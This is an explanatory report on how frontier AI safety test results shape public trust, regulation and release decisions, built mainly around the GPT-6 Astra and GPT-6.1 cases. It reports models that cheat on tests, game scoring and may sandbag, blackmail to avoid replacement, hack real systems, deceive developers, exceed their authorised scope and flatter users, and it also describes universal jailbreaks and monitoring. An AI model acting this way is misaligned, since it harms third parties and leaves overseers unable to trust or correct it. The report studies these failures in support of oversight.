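# How Safety Test Results for Frontier AI Models Affect Public Trust, Regulation and Release Decisions

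## Safety tests, how they are published and who reads them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, as do government institutes and a few independent groups. Such a test is called a safety evaluation, and each reported result is called a finding. In response to a finding, a company may delay a model or offer it only to selected users, or a government may intervene. People who read about the result may trust AI companies less, or occasionally more.

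Organised testing of this kind is only a few years old. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a commitment to follow government guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains. At the summit it launched the AI Safety Institute, the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States founded a counterpart inside the Commerce Department, and in June 2025 the Trump administration re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen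 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### What the tests measure

A safety evaluation can measure what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold.

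Tests of ability measure skills that could endanger the public. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, the main ones are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. In one early test, researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute quizzed language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. The institute (2024) reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in those two years.

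Evaluators also use slower methods, because a model's good quiz score does not show that a novice could make a pathogen with its help. In red-teaming, experts in a field question the model at length and try to break its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. In agent evaluations, evaluators give the model software tools and a long task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system.

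Tests of tendency measure what a model does when it has a choice, because its ability to cause harm does not show how often it will misbehave unprompted. Much of this work concerns alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks, each with clear rules and an intended route to the flag. All five tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly forbade. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

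Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as trained refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and limits on access. Evaluators test them by attacking them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. The experts had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that added the jailbreak to each query and kept it working through long exchanges.

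A developer can often fix a jailbreak by repairing the filter that let it through. An ability is harder to remove, so developers usually add protections around the model. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company responded with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and tighter security around its own use of the model.

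### Why a passed test does not prove safety

A score depends on the set-up of the test as well as on the model. An agent works through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. It also has a budget, which evaluators count in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In one set of UK AISI cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the largest budget. Testing only up to 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated how dangerous the models were.

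Scores can also be too high. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. When those successes were not counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. CAISI had the same problem and built a tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating.

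These tests are therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that carries out a cyberattack under test, without cheating, has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with this harness and budget. OpenAI accepts this and wants testers to present a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving as they put in more effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and treats the fundamental limits of such tests as unsolved.

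Models that suspect they are being tested make the problem worse, because their good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how they behave the rest of the time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform (sandbag) when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, against 0% of the comparison samples. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

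The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) has said from the beginning that its tests do not certify AI systems as safe. In February 2024, it wrote that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and are not meant to designate any system as "safe". *Our First Year*, by the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, says the tests are not "government safety certificates".

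A bad result needs careful reading too, because controlled tests don't reproduce real-world conditions. When UK AISI summed up two years of testing in December 2025, the UK government cautioned in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the results were not an assessment of real-world risks at the time. The results described what the systems could do under test conditions.

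### Who tests, when, and with what access

Developers know their models best and do much of the testing themselves. They also have an interest in the results, which is one reason to bring in outside testers, known as third-party evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders may check the developer's own tests, use their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. The Forum mentions METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo's tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It also concedes that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards.

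Government institutes have knowledge of national security that private evaluators rarely have. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by its parent agency, NIST. (The title is the name the centre took in autumn 2026, and most of its published work carries the old one.) Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, ABC News reported. UK AISI has no power to stop a launch. It describes itself as a "secondary check" rather than a regulator, and it disclaims responsibility for release decisions.

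Testing can happen during training, before release or after it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it tested some models before release and kept testing after release to see how they performed in use. It thought evaluators should ideally test again whenever risk might rise sharply: when a model in training passes the previous best, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, or when someone finds a new way around safeguards.

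Evaluators often have little time to test a model before launch. The institute's quick automated checks took one to two weeks, and a full examination with expert red-teamers could take several. To save time, its staff wrote and reviewed their experiments before the model arrived. Two years later, there was pressure to test even earlier. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge "during AI development itself". OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start to use it.

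How much outside testers can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. A tester with only the public version may see it refuse a dangerous request without learning whether it could have complied. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, along with the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. It gets at least some of this. UK AISI has explained that, as a trusted partner, it can disable the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning traces, the written record of their intermediate steps.

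The Forum takes a narrower view. It says evaluators should get only the information they need, and companies should protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Access is voluntary, so the companies ultimately decide what to share. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from UK AISI.

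### Where findings appear

The most regular source is the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards vary considerably in what they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three from spring 2025 using a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The three cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 checklist items were covered in full or in part by at least one card. None of the cards covered the other seven, which included sample questions and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

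Such gaps can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as the earlier model o1, so there appeared to be no progress. But OpenAI had used an easy format, in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran both models on a format that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the o3 card came out.

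Outside evaluators also publish reports. UK AISI posted its results on GPT-5.5's hacking ability and noted that this was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Research papers usually cover a method or a general weakness rather than one product. A February 2026 UK AISI paper, which appears in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, describes an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Incident disclosures describe something that went wrong, as when UK AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

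Other findings are shared only in confidential briefings to developers and officials. UK AISI publishes only some of its results because many contain sensitive material, and it keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can game the tests. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

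### From a finding to its effects

The developer's decision-makers often hear of a finding first, because outside evaluators who test before release aim to report back in time for the company to act. The company's response depends partly on its safety framework, its published rules on which test results require which safeguards. Officials may learn of the same finding in a briefing or from a public report. Ilott and Leung say the purpose of government testing is to give ministers "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

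The press and the public learn of test results shortly after the first readers do. UK AISI published its cheating study on 21 July 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) appeared the next day. The headline is accurate, but it omits that there were five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, cheated about one time in seven. Two weeks later, UK AISI and another tester disclosed that models had targeted outside systems, and Axios reported this the same day in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

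Sometimes readers miss the context of a test result altogether. In a well-known stress test, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere closed off a model's other options until blackmail looked like its best way to avoid replacement, and some people took the result for normal behaviour. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, points out in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that the team had led with the artificial set-up in everything it said about the study, and that researchers are not necessarily to blame for misreadings. He may be right, but a misread finding can still change people's opinions.

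Any of these audiences can change a release. The company can hold the model back, officials can press or order it to do so, and customers and voters can lead either to rethink its decision. Their reactions also affect later testing, and evaluators change how they test after their own failures. After its August disclosure, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

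## How a developer's own rules turn a test result into a release decision

When tests show that a frontier model may be dangerous, the developer usually consults its own safety framework. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own rules, judges for itself whether it has followed them, and can change them. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

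### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the procedure step by step. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company looks in three areas for abilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

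Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development too, even if it never plans to release the model, because an insider could misuse the model or the model could cause harm by itself.

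Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

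Staff then report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and no score automatically determines its conclusion. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the model needs a deep dive.

This judgement is hard to make near a threshold. A model's failure on a test proves little, so a developer may be unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even though nobody has shown that it has. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, though it had not established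 that Opus 4 could do it. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 on 22 May with its stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary set.

Anthropic could do this without a long delay because it had prepared. In October 2024, its published policy updates described the ASL-3 protections it was planning (Anthropic, 2026): checks on who gets access, filters that read prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. That argument is reasonable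 for biological weapons, but Anthropic still relaxed a standard just before it had to meet it.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident of this, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

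Once a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI first lists the ways severe harm could happen, through either a malicious user or a model acting on its own. For each, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a level of performance they must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then judges the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants the group's demands for further action to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

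OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but gives no number for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better organised than the old one, but criticises OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff support this process, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

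Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of which has been in force since July, ties release decisions to a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes this report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The company's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, of their decision.

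Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. If a model had reached a threshold, the February 2025 version of the company's framework, since revised, allowed general release only after a corporate governance body had accepted a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

None of these three procedures lets an outsider veto a release. Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside review. Independent experts can see its Risk Reports with minimal redactions and publish their criticism. Anthropic must arrange a full review of this kind if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted important information from the public version. It must also arrange an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

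The companies also track different dangers. Anthropic's current thresholds cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. They don't cover cyberattacks, so a finding that a model can break into well-defended computers would not by itself meet any of Anthropic's thresholds, while the same finding can stop development at OpenAI.

### What happens when rivals are less careful

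A company that delays a model for safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. All three frameworks allow for this, in different ways.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare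 for.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has kept one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For example, if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make jailbreaks and theft unlikely to succeed even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

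Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for Anthropic means models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, provided that all those with such models have strong safety measures. Neither commitment applies in a close race against rivals with weak safety measures, where the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The company added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

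OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in force unless it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It may then relax its own requirements in that area, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's equivalent is an internal check. If a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust, not just the two officers, must approve the Risk Report. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 text, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

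These differences became visible in August 2026, when OpenAI was holding back a model. Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. It nevertheless said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

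On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule this level out. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay the release, and a White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

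The monitoring required roughly 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data, so it built a new test. This used 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that V8's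 maintainers did not yet know about.

The most informative results came from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, Astra built an attack that started when the browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Against the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

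Other results were less dramatic. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of hacking ability, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. More time or better tools might have changed that result, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, so the company had to use its judgement. It chose the more cautious classification.

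OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Its main evidence on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card that low scores for earlier models were to be expected, because attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch those.

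As evidence on the risk of harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI cited a test based on a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

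OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Ordinary users could have Astra review code for security but not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and other trusted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI expected the limits to block some legitimate security work. The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

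### Why the top threshold did not prevent release

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model at any risk level, even "critical", can be released if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That rating also took safeguards into account, but it limited how much risk could remain with them in place. The 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work.

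For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company therefore writes the standard that ends the halt, and release depends on its own judgement that the safeguards work. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards worked. It did not argue that rivals had weaker protections, so it did not need its clause on competitors.

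The delay happened largely because the standard did not exist yet. In April 2025, OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already near the Critical threshold. OpenAI had to strengthen and test much of its protection during the delay, whereas Anthropic had applied safeguards to Opus 4 that it had outlined seven months earlier.

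Whether OpenAI halted development is debatable. On 7 August it stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run after one of the summer's training pauses. In OpenAI's defence, it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it tightened security as soon as it suspected this. One could object that the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that are only forecast to reach the Critical level.

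On 28 September, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a written rule.

### The case against releasing Astra

Transformer called the launch irresponsible, arguing mainly that the evidence of Astra's good behaviour is unreliable because Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access, similarly concluded that Astra showed too much awareness of testing for the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own results to be good evidence of whether the model was aligned. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

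OpenAI presents the perfect score in the test based on the Hugging Face incident as a sign of better alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, was not encouraged that particular bad behaviours had fallen from a high rate to about zero. To Greenblatt, this looked like fixing specific problems one by one without changing the underlying motives.

An independent test supports the critics. In a UK AISI simulation resembling the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code, invented fake identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions to a project so that its developers would later accept the malicious code. In some runs it did this even though its instructions explicitly denied it internet access. UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have acted differently in the real world, because it often considered that the environment might be simulated.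 This caveat is only partly reassuring, because other companies' models had wrongly concluded in earlier incidents that parts of the real world were simulated.

Some OpenAI staff were uneasy, including Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring and was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked.

OpenAI responds that it does not depend on any single safeguard. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer that can stop a task. It admits that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or act too late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the delay a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than how long they wait.

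OpenAI's case is stronger on misuse than on misalignment. Keeping the most dangerous abilities from most users reduces misuse whether or not Astra behaved honestly in tests, and outsiders can test the filters by attacking them. The claim that Astra will stay within its limits depends much more on tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. A framework that requires only sufficient safeguards leaves OpenAI to decide how much that weakness matters.

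### How well frameworks predict decisions

Astra's case raises the question of how much an outsider can learn from these documents in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

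The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods. Governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and the combined best practices (75%).

Several weaknesses make decisions hard to predict. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, as OpenAI had done for Critical models, instead of specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying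 to hold it to account.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The researchers also used demanding standards from industries with decades of experience, and acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34% predates its February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause and added regular Risk Reports.

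A reader of OpenAI's framework in July 2026 could have predicted that a Critical finding would bring tighter security and some delay. The framework did not specify what safeguards would be enough, so the reader could not have known whether the delay would last a month or a year.

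## Models withheld, delayed or withdrawn after safety tests

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of what the model could do. Companies have also held models back because of how they behaved in tests or because their safeguards were not good enough. Safety frameworks give less guidance on these cases because most of their thresholds describe abilities. Under OpenAI's rules, a model does not become High or Critical just because it misleads users more often than the last one did, so the company has to decide for itself how much deception it will accept.

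### Four earlier cases

OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. By today's standards it had little evidence of danger, only fluent samples and a guess about how people might use them. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been unnecessary, or the slow release may have given people time to prepare.

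In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and rash decisions. The usual test scores had looked good, and users who tried the update early had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it released the update anyway. Users soon complained, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It admitted that it should have listened to the testers, and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even if it could not measure them precisely.

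A month later, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even inside the company. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem, and it released the finished model on 22 May without announcing any delay. Anthropic never sold the version Apollo had tested, so the release did not simply override Apollo's advice.

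In July 2025 OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests. He said he did not know how long they would take, and noted that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI's researchers then trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. The company released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

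### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports Jain as saying that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

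These faults may be connected to an improvement. Jain said that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Persistence is useful when an agent meets an ordinary obstacle, such as a program that crashes, but the obstacle may also be a limit that somebody set on purpose. An agent that lacks permission to open a database, for example, could stop and ask, or it could look for someone else's password. The two faults are worse together because, if the agent then misleads the user about what it did, the user may never learn that it went too far.

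GPT-6.1 also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it called the model its most aligned to date and reported that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. GPT-6.1 was supposed to improve on Astra less than two months later. Its worse results suggest that good safety results for one model do not carry over reliably to the next, even within the same family.

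The public learned the direction of the change but little about its size. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noted the next day that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, said that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Deception might have risen from one task in a thousand to two in a thousand, or to one in ten, and outsiders could not tell which was closer to the truth. They also could not judge whether the model had failed a strict standard or a lenient one.

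News reports also differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont wrote that the company was delaying the model, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release it. Ray's description fits better, because OpenAI gave up on this version. But it kept the base model, which developers train further to shape its behaviour. Jackson reported that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base while it worked on the failings. OpenAI therefore lost some time and the later training that had gone into GPT-6.1, but not the most expensive part of the work.

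OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. Customers who had expected a new model in October waited two to six weeks longer than they had expected. Scoring well on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be only partial evidence that GPT-6.2 fixed the problem. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove it, and that developers need to show that the improvement holds elsewhere.

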